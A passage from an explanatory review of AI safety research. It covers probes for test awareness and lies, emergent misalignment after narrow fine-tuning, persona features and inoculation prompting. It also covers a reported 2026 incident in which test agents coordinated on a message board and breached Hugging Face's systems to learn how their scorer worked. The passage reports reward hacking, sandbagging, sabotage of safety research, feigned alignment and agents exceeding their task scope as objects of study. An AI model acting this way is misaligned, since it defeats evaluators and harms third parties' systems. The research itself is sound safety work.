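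Changing the direction affected what the models wrote, but reading it barely helped to predict what they would write. This is the reverse of the yellow fingers, which predict cancer without causing it. The two results are compatible because the strongest pushes were about as long as the activation vector itself. A push that large can change what a model writes even if the direction normally varies too little to predict it. Since the researchers built the direction from phrases like "AI evaluator", a strong push may also work much like inserting those words into the prompt, and could make a model write about evaluators even if the state seldom has that effect at its natural strength.

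A developer may be able to keep using a probe through some updates to the same model. Heidari and colleagues built the direction separately at four stages of training for the two Olmo models. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The directions built after the first round of fine-tuning were almost the same, with cosines of at least 0.998, but the direction from before fine-tuning had a cosine of only 0.72 or 0.83 with them. The effect of steering still varied between stages.

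### A test, or the style of a test

MASK prompts differ from WildChat conversations in topic, style and length as well as in being tests. Heidari and colleagues argue that the direction is unlikely to consist mainly of surface features, because the two versions in each of their 16 pairs matched in style. But the MASK and WildChat prompts that the probe had to sort still differed in style. If the direction for "AI evaluator" overlaps with one for stiff, exam-like writing, the probe could separate the two sources by style alone.

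*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) deals with this by varying format and purpose independently, using test prompts and ordinary requests in both a benchmark format and a casual one. A language model rewrote real users' queries as benchmark items to produce the ordinary requests in benchmark format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that, in this experiment, probes trained in the usual way, to distinguish benchmarks from chat, mainly tracked format. Training on pairs that separated format from purpose recovered a genuine signal of purpose.

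Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, kept the tasks the same and varied the wording of the contrast. Pairing six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use gave 36 directions for each model. Two directions built from the same wording and different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions built from different wordings had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68°.

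Wording can change a study's conclusions. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, larger models appeared better at distinguishing tests from use under 21 of the 36 wordings and worse under the other 15. Only 0.8% of the variation in scores came from the model alone, and most of the rest came from how particular models responded to particular wordings. Noël also found that a classifier that only counted words could separate the test items in a standard scoring set from the ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.993. A probe can therefore do well on that set without detecting anything about being tested.

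Noël's conclusion is about the method and leaves open whether models represent being tested. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the wordings, and this common part is a better candidate for such a representation than any single direction. Until researchers isolate it, "the model is in the state of being tested" has to mean something closer to "the activations resemble those produced by this particular test announcement". This is still a statement about the model's internals, but whether it is true depends on the context researchers chose when they built the probe. Noël estimates that comparing models would take about nine wordings even on favourable assumptions, whereas most studies use one.

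### Probes for lies

The best results for deception probes look much stronger. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) told four Gemma 3 models (1 to 27 billion parameters) to answer factual questions either honestly or with deliberate falsehoods. Probes trained on some of the questions reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on the others.

Kumar then had the models reply in eight different writing styles. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the model with 4 billion parameters and to 0.485, no better than guessing, for the largest. Probes also did badly on kinds of deception that they had not trained on. These are the figures for the largest model:

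| Trained on | Tested on instructed falsehoods | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed falsehoods | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The 0.15 means that a probe trained on instructed falsehoods usually scored honest answers higher than answers that contradicted the model's own belief, so a developer who relied on it would have been better off without a probe.

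Kumar attributes the failures on style to narrow training data. When the training data included four of the eight styles, the largest model's probe reached 0.983 on the other four. But Kumar also chose a new layer for this comparison, and a probe trained at that layer without the extra styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the change of layer, and the varied data added about 0.06. Under either explanation, the activations contained a signal that the original probe had missed.

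It is less clear that this signal was deception. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. For two of the models, Kumar separated these examples from the successful lies and found that the probes detected both groups almost perfectly. The probes had apparently learned to detect the instruction to lie, whether or not the model followed it. Kumar notes that the signal could still indicate an intention to deceive. But the developer could have learned about the instruction just by reading the system prompt.

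Other results fit this interpretation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of five probes trained on pairs with identical replies, where only the system prompt distinguished honest from deceptive cases. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on a new set with the same structure. On role-plays where the deception was in the content of the reply, the best scored 0.706. Another group's probe reached 0.964 on the role-plays with a much larger model, so size may also matter. If a probe has learned to detect the system prompt, it should fail when nobody tells the model to lie.

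### Coordinates made from characters

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried to restrict what a probe can learn. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer the same questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations over each character's answers to get one vector per character. They then found the three directions along which these vectors varied most (the first three *principal components*) and trained probes only on each reply's position along those directions. A probe with only three inputs has less opportunity to learn the quirks of one dataset.

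These probes transferred better than probes on the full activations for most pairs of datasets, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. Mahadik and Skapars also tried a direction that needs no training on labelled lies, the average vector for deceptive characters minus the average for honest ones.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, repeated this on Llama-3.3-70B. An ordinary probe averaged 0.983 on the dataset it was trained on and 0.732 on the others. On those other datasets, the three-component version scored 0.639, while the simple difference between deceptive and honest characters scored 0.832. That rose to 0.916 when the researchers added ten characters who either denied knowing something, sincerely or not, or plainly stated what they knew. With the longer list of characters, the method also scored higher than the ordinary probe on Mistral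 and Gemma, but it scored lower on Qwen, even after the researchers got Qwen to stay in character more often.

These directions may not be specific to deception. Al Zami and colleagues also built directions from randomly chosen characters and then added more random characters. About one in six of these directions improved by at least as much as the original had with the ten new characters, so that gain could be due to chance. When the researchers left out one dataset, the best direction of all came from characters who flatter people and characters who criticise them, none of whom had instructions to deceive. It scored 0.936, compared with 0.917 for the direction made from liars. (How characters inside a model can drive its behaviour is a matter for the next section.)

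The dataset they left out contains lies about knowledge, in which a model claims not to know an answer that earlier tests showed it knew. A direction built only from the ten new characters flagged 88% of these lies but also 95% of honest denials, because it responded to the wording of a denial. On Llama, where the lie and the honest denial were the same sentence, "I do not know the answer," none of the main character directions exceeded the range of random directions.

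Al Zami and colleagues then tried to detect knowledge instead of deception. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and wrote the same denial of knowledge into the model's reply to each. The difference between the two sets' average activations gave a direction for knowing the answer. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials with an AUROC of 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, but barely beat random directions on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, though that test had only 34 lies. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so subject matter could account for some of the success.

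### The wrong variable, or several

These failures have two possible explanations. Models may have a general inner state of deceiving that the probes missed because they learned to detect something easier, such as the instruction to lie or the wording of a denial. Or there may be no such general state, and different lies may come from different states that share a name, just as "jade" refers to two minerals.

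*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) provides some evidence for the first explanation. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed (*sandbagging*). They reduced the role-play activations to 100 principal components and searched for small sets of components that would transfer. They chose the components using labelled examples from the new setting, but fitted the probe's weights only on the role-plays.

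| Tested on | Full activations | Components chosen from descriptions | Components chosen with labels from the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that conceal insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The role-play data therefore contained directions that worked in other settings, but the ordinary probe had relied on different ones. The middle column shows how much of the improvement is possible without data from the new setting. A language model read the examples at each end of every component, described the difference and judged how well it would generalise. The 19 components it rated highest closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. In a third test, a follow-up on insider trading, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

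But the search chose mostly different components for each setting. It chose 13 for the insider trading reports, 7 for the follow-up and 14 for sandbagging, and only 5 appeared in more than one set. This suggests that each new setting had its own usable direction, as the second explanation predicts.

Kumar also concludes that deception is not a single direction, partly because the first principal component of the activations gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. This is a weak argument, because the direction along which activations vary most need not be the one that best separates lies from honest answers. A linear probe trained on all the activations uses a single direction too, and Kumar's probes were nearly perfect within one dataset. The probes' failures to transfer from one kind of deception to another are better evidence for the conclusion.

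A direct way to look for a common state is to train a probe on many kinds of lies at once. When Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on all but one of Llama's datasets and tested it on the one left out, it averaged 0.850, or 0.915 without the lies about knowledge. A single direction can therefore rank most of these lies fairly well. But the direction made from flatterers and critics did at least as well, so what these lies share may have more to do with the role the model is playing than with deceiving anyone.

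Steering could help identify a state that affects behaviour, but the evidence is limited. On another collection of lies by Llama, the character direction and a probe trained on instructed lies did about equally well (AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.971). Al Zami and colleagues then used both to steer the model through 27 role-plays in which it had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. The character direction cut the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20, while the probe's direction made no clear difference. Comparing AUROCs alone would not have revealed this contrast. However, the character direction may have worked only by making the model talk like a spin doctor, and a single AI reader assigned the scores.

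*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) also describes a probe that predicted lies without giving control over them. Trained on one family of small models, the probe detected lies in two other families with an average AUROC of 0.933. Because the models do not share coordinates, Nyoma used a representation that does not depend on any one model's axes. But adding the deception direction to honest runs produced incoherent text instead of lies in all eight attempts, and subtracting it from lies never produced the truth. The prompts for the lies mostly followed one template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

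The definition of lying also gives a reason to expect several states. Al Zami and colleagues, following the benchmark they use, define a lie as an assertion that the model believes to be false. This is a relation between a belief and a statement, and two lies on different subjects may share neither. A model might also have a state that represents the mismatch between them, and a probe for that state could work for every kind of lie. None of these experiments has isolated such a state.

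A developer does not have to wait for it, and can check the two halves of the definition separately. The knowledge direction estimates whether the model knows the answer, and the reply shows whether the model claims to know it. Neither is a sign of lying on its own, since a model that knows the answer usually gives it and many denials of knowledge are true. The combination covers only lies about knowledge, and it would still need a threshold that works in the new deployment. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. At those thresholds, none of the six detectors they compared, including one that used the knowledge direction, caught half of the lies on any model.

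## Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Most of the detectors described so far were applied to models whose weights stayed fixed, but fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in ways that are not obvious from the training examples. In the best-known case, training on a few thousand examples of one bad habit made models misbehave in unrelated conversations. Some researchers attribute this to a state inside the model and others to the requests in the training prompts, and each explanation has led to a remedy.

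### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant gave them code with security holes, without warning. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts contained cues from coding.

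Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One contained secure code. The other contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made models misbehave on unrelated questions. Since the assistant's responses in the second dataset were identical to those in the original, the difference must have come from how the code related to the request. Training on insecure code therefore leads to broad misbehaviour if the users did not ask for insecure code. This condition describes the context of training, not deployment.

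The effect does not depend on code. For the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote similar datasets of wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training GPT-4o on any of the wrong-answer datasets made it broadly misaligned, whereas training it on the matching correct answers did not. The results were much the same for a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

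Researchers also used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a high score. When they rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, it too became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

### Finding the persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for the inner change with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

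h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction called a *feature*, and fᵢ measures how active that feature is. For any one token, nearly all the fᵢ are zero. The list had 2.1 million features, learned from GPT-4o's activations on part of its *pretraining* data, the large body of text that a model learns from first. The search then had four steps:

1. Run the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and calculate how much the average activation of each feature changes.
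2. Keep the 1,000 features that increase most.
3. Steer with each of them, and keep the ten that most strongly control misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. Read the texts that activate these ten features most.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". It was also active on prompts that tell a model to play a character in order to get round its safeguards. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil villain. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm.

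These results suggest why narrow training has broad effects. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains. Fine-tuning rewards insecure code, and strengthening a villain makes such code more likely, along with the villain's other behaviour. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls such directions "gateway features" because training can reduce errors faster by moving along them than by learning the narrow habit alone.

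"The model has adopted a bad persona" is too coarse to predict which bad behaviour will follow. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature increased factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and their sarcasm features were more active.

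The method also worked on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026). Steering single features raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62% and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that matched the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

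Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Persona Vectors*, started from a named trait instead of a change in the model. They took a model's activations when a prompt told it to show a trait, such as being evil, and subtracted its activations when a prompt told it to suppress that trait. *Where is the Mind?* reports that the resulting vectors predicted and controlled the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning caused. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors taken from a model early in pretraining still steered the finished version. A statement about a model's internal states may therefore still hold after extensive further training of the same model.

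### Predicting what a dataset will do

The increase in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models that Wang and colleagues studied from the aligned ones. They had chosen the feature partly because its activation increased in misaligned models, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. A harder test is whether the increase appears before a model misbehaves.

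The researchers replaced part of a set of 6,000 good examples with bad ones. Misalignment on the test questions first appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the toxic persona was already substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad. In a separate experiment on cheating in coding tasks, the persona also became more active in a model that scored 0% on the misalignment questions but had become more deceptive in other tests.

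Part of this early warning may come from the type of measurement. An average activation can show a small shift, whereas a count of bad answers stays at zero until the model gives one. A fairer comparison would measure the probability the model assigns to a fixed set of bad answers, which can also rise before the model writes one.

The model may also have misbehaved in situations the test questions did not cover. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and found that even 5% insecure code led to misaligned answers when a prompt asked for the reply as a Python string, a format that resembles code. The two experiments used different good examples, so this does not show that the toxic persona feature was raised by the same problem. But a raised feature can be consistent with a clean score on standard questions.

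### Requesting the unwanted behaviour

The security-class control suggests that developers can prevent the spread without looking inside the model by changing the training prompts to ask for the bad behaviour. They then leave out this request when people use the model. Two groups published this idea in October 2025 under the name *inoculation prompting*.

In a simple example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. It later wrote Spanish in ordinary letters if the training prompts instead included an instruction about capitals.

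Training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow habits. A prompt with similar wording but no mention of the bad behaviour did not help, so the content of the request mattered.

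Tan and colleagues think that the request makes the training answers less surprising, and so reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. Suppose a model chooses between a good and a bad answer, and the bad answer has probability p = σ(z). Training on the bad answer minimises −log p, whose slope with respect to z is −(1 − p). The push towards the bad answer has a strength of 0.95 if p starts at 0.05, but only 0.2 if the request has already raised p to 0.8. Training therefore changes the weights less in the second case.

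If this explanation is right, prompts that bring out more of the bad behaviour before training should give better protection. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, using tasks that taught models to cheat on code, flatter users, rely on a false correlation or write abusive replies. In four of five cases, the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the behaviour and how well it inoculated was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, no correlation could be calculated because none of the prompts made the original model cheat, but some still inoculated well. Those prompts may have made cheating more likely, but still too rare to appear in a sample.

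Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly affect how well it works. In the flattery experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". The relational statement "training does not spread a behaviour that the prompts request" leaves out such differences, so it does not guarantee that a particular request will work.

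### Permission to cheat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic case, using reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training in which a model could earn a high score by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. According to Dubiński and colleagues, telling models in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable reduced this broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use the technique in training Claude.

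Replications have had mixed results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so the model had to cheat to pass. They scored its misalignment from 0 to 1 across a range of simulated situations, including one where it could frame a colleague for a financial offence. Five runs with no countermeasure scored between 0.25 and 0.36. When they added to the prompt that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the model still learned to cheat, but its scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

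Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, did not reproduce the benefit of inoculation in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They tested open models, which *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* identifies as versions of Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS. A prompt that asked the model to cheat led to the highest average misalignment. But the error bars were wide and most of the rates were low, and inoculation cannot prevent much misalignment in a model that would have developed little without it. In a reply to a reader, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

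### Cues that bring the behaviour back

Inoculated models can still misbehave when a prompt resembles their training. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" brought back broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code, although the sentence asks for good behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment* and also found it after other remedies:

| How the model was trained | Misaligned on ordinary questions | Misaligned with a cue |
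|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 8.7% when bored on a fishing trip |
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% when the reply has a code format |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | Near 0% | 0.41% when the reply has a code format |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code for a security class | Near 0% | 7.1% when the question mentions a class |

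The last row qualifies the original control experiment. Asking for the insecure code did not fully prevent the spread in GPT-4.1, because some of the misbehaviour returned when prompts resembled those in training. In GPT-4o, the model Betley and colleagues originally studied, the rate with the same cue was only 0.3%. The remaining misbehaviour is broad when cued, and can include extreme opinions or harmful advice unrelated to code.

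The cues can be hard to guess. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned facts about Hitler's life as though they were its own, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never said their name was Hitler. With the training instruction, they said it almost every time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often led them to say it. A different inoculation prompt left far fewer cues, so the problem depends partly on the wording.

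Anthropic's training may leave less of this misalignment behind because it used answers that the model itself had produced under the inoculation prompt, and those answers included written reasoning. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to tell obvious lies, its misalignment rate under the training prompt was 21.6% after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1% after training on answers with their reasoning and 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they only approximate reinforcement learning.

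Outer and inner conditions can be compared by how well they predict which prompts will bring the behaviour back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated two Qwen2.5 models with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt during training on bad advice. The smaller model then gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. They tried many other system prompts and predicted the effect of each with two measures. One compared the prompt's text with that of the inoculation prompt. The other compared the model's activations just before the reply with its average activations on the inoculated training examples.

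| Rank correlation with the behaviour | Similar activations | Similar text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7-billion-parameter model | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14-billion-parameter model | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7-billion-parameter model | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14-billion-parameter model | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The internal measure clearly predicted better here, but the comparison favoured it in two ways. The researchers chose the layer with the best correlation, whereas the text measure had nothing to tune. Similarity of wording is also a weak version of a relational condition. A better one might describe what a prompt does, such as specifying what kind of assistant the model is. "You write secure code" and "You are a malicious, evil assistant" both do this, despite their opposite meanings.

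The internal measure also depends on knowing the training context. Its reference point is the average activation on the inoculated examples, so someone with only the finished model cannot calculate it. Kwon and colleagues also note that they measured correlations and did not test whether the similar activations cause the behaviour to return.

### What each remedy requires

Inoculation requires a developer to anticipate a problem. It is reassuring that the same "malicious" prompt worked for both insecure code and odd artistic tastes, but a developer who saw only the art dataset would have had little reason to add it. With steering, developers can wait until the misbehaviour appears, but they need access to the activations and a test that reveals the misbehaviour. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the training data, the toxic persona was still among the top 100, but they needed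 the test questions to find out which features controlled misalignment.

| Remedy | What the developer must know | Models in which it reduced broad misalignment | Known problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a persona feature during use | Which feature controls the behaviour | GPT-4o and four open models | Strong steering makes answers incoherent |
| Fine-tune again on good examples | That the model has become misaligned | GPT-4o | Some misbehaviour remains behind cues |
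| Request or permit the behaviour in training | What the data may teach, before training starts | GPT-4.1, Qwen, Llama and Anthropic's models | Cues bring the behaviour back, and results depend on wording |

Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and after just 35 small steps of fine-tuning it gave bad answers to only 0.1% of the test questions. Retraining on correct health advice instead reduced bad answers to 0.5%, but that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The results in *Conditional misalignment* are a reason to repeat the test with cues from the original training.

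Wichers and colleagues also applied inoculation to examples without the unwanted behaviour and found no significant loss on the intended tasks, though one model became worse at following instructions after training on Reddit replies. Jose and Stastny note that in reinforcement learning, asking a model to cheat can make it learn to cheat sooner. A developer who wants to stop the cheating itself, and not just its spread, still has to fix the tasks.

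Chen and colleagues' work also suggests a remedy that combines the two approaches by steering the model towards the unwanted trait during training and stopping afterwards. This *preventative steering* works like an inoculation prompt, but uses a vector instead of words. David Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences, including this one, and found that mixing in carefully chosen general examples worked best. That is a variant of the method that left hidden cues in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

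### One chain or two causes

The internal and relational accounts cover different parts of one causal chain. Training on examples of bad behaviour that nobody requested strengthens a persona in the model, a later prompt activates it, and the model then gives a bad answer. Changing the training prompts interrupts the chain before the persona becomes stronger, while subtracting the feature interrupts it just before the answer.

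Some evidence favours this view. Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that "You are Bob" means answering in Spanish. They then used that sentence as the inoculation prompt while training on Spanish answers in capitals. It prevented the Spanish from spreading about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did, although the sentence doesn't mention the language. The effect of a training prompt therefore depends on what the model already associates with it. (The corresponding sentence for capitals, "You are Alice", worked less well.)

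A result from Jose and Stastny is harder to explain. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. If inoculation works by making the model believe that cheating is acceptable, these documents should have worked too. Instead, the four runs that used them scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all above the five ordinary runs. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of these four runs scoring highest would have been 1 in 126.

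Their explanation is that documents can create a new association but not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being bad. In support, documents that linked reward hacking to a particular school of ethics did make the cheating models favour that school.

Another possible explanation is that the inoculation prompt works partly as a cue. Because the prompt is present in training and absent in the tests, the model can learn to misbehave only when the prompt is present. A belief in the weights is present in both, so it cannot act as this kind of cue. Running the inoculated Llama models through the same tests with the training prompt in place would help decide between these explanations. If they misbehaved as badly as the models without inoculation, it would mean that the prompt had confined the misbehaviour to contexts that include it instead of preventing the misbehaviour.

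Inoculating a model in advance can work to some extent. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that, after training on risky advice, one version of this method reduced misalignment from 0.49 to 0.21 on similar questions and from 0.41 to 0.17 on others. Ordinary inoculation prompts did better on the similar questions and about equally well on the others.

The experiment suggested earlier for trust and desperation could be adapted to test this chain. Researchers could train one model on insecure code with the inoculation prompt and another without it, and measure the toxic persona in both on the same questions. They could then steer the inoculated model just enough to raise the feature to its level in the other one. Let r₀ be the rate of misaligned answers without inoculation, r₁ the rate with it, and r₂ the rate after this steering. The share of inoculation's effect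 that passes through the feature is roughly

(r₂ − r₁) / (r₀ − r₁).

With invented rates of 20%, 1% and 15%, the share would be 14/19, or about 74%. A share near 1 would mean the training prompts are irrelevant once the feature is fixed, at least for these questions, while a share near 0 would mean inoculation prevents misbehaviour in some other way. Random directions of the same length would again serve as a control.

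The answer may differ between kinds of inoculation prompt. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" probably activates the toxic persona during training, so training doesn't need to change the weights to produce it. A prompt that permits cheating should instead keep the persona inactive, because an ordinary helpful assistant could then cheat without being malicious. Both prompts could leave the trained model with a weak toxic persona. Measuring the persona feature during training would show whether the two prompts work differently.

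## How the 2026 breaches by AI agents were explained

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The experiments described so far set a condition and measured its effects, but investigators of a real incident have to infer the causes from what happened. Some of their explanations refer to what the agents wanted, and others to the agents' tasks, surroundings and training.

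Most of the agents in the breaches discussed here were being tested rather than used in ordinary deployment. According to OpenAI's incident report, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents also lacked the system prompt and the automatic reviewer that OpenAI provides in its products. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

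OpenAI also let outsiders study the agents' records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agreed scope covered the agents' reasoning and collaboration but not how training had produced the behaviour, which OpenAI investigated itself. This division partly explains why the two reports differ in emphasis.

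### What the agents were after

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's August report also describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer, the software that graded them, worked. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. They had also worked out which answer the scorer counted as correct, but they thought it would check the record of each run and fail any agent that had not obtained the answer in the intended way.

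As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents were wrong to think the scorer checked how they got their answers. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answer they already had. They had got the idea from a paper about ExploitGym. So "agents attack when the scorer checks how they got their answers" would be the wrong relational statement, because this scorer did not check. The condition could be that the agent believes there is a check, which is internal, or that it has read a paper describing one, which is relational. As in Fodor's example of John and the girl next door, what the agents did depended on how they represented the scorer.

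The evidence for the motive comes from the agents' chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records, many millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
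| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents had both of the first two reasons, so these labels cannot show which mattered more. GPT-5.6 Sol also labelled each agent's main motive, choosing information about the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. If about 15 of the 60 belonged in the second group, the two groups would be equal. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels closely, and they note that an agent might look for other agents' records to learn about the scorer.

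GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Even if the labels were all correct, the reason an agent writes down may not be what caused its action. OpenAI had deactivated the research model, so Wijk and colleagues could not test whether it would still attack if they changed its beliefs about the scorer. Their claim about motive is closer to an internal statement than to a relational one, but it is based on text rather than on measuring or steering activations.

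There is better evidence that the agents knew they were breaking the rules, although Fortune had suggested that they might not have considered their actions cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and that ethical doubts rarely stopped them. One agent decided to go on because "task impossible, peers doing it," both of which are facts about its surroundings.

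### Impossible tasks and other agents

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages from other agents. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22%, but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

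(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Part of this difference may be due to time. An agent that solves its task stops, while one with an impossible task can continue until its budget runs out. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. Comparing agents on solved and unsolved tasks after the same number of steps would help show how much the task itself mattered.

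An impossible task was also not enough to make an agent join the attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000 and distributed the tasks evenly, about 4,400 had a task that no model had solved, but only about 1,200 agents used the board. Joining was far more common among agents already on the board, and over 90% of the 533 that had been there for at least four hours before the attack took part. This is a clear relational regularity, but most of these agents had found the board while looking for ways to cheat. An agent that came across such a board during ordinary work might behave differently.

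The most direct evidence that deployment context affects what a model does comes from an experiment OpenAI ran after the incident. It measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI changed only the context, using the system prompt and surrounding software from its products. However, OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together and did not publish the original rate.

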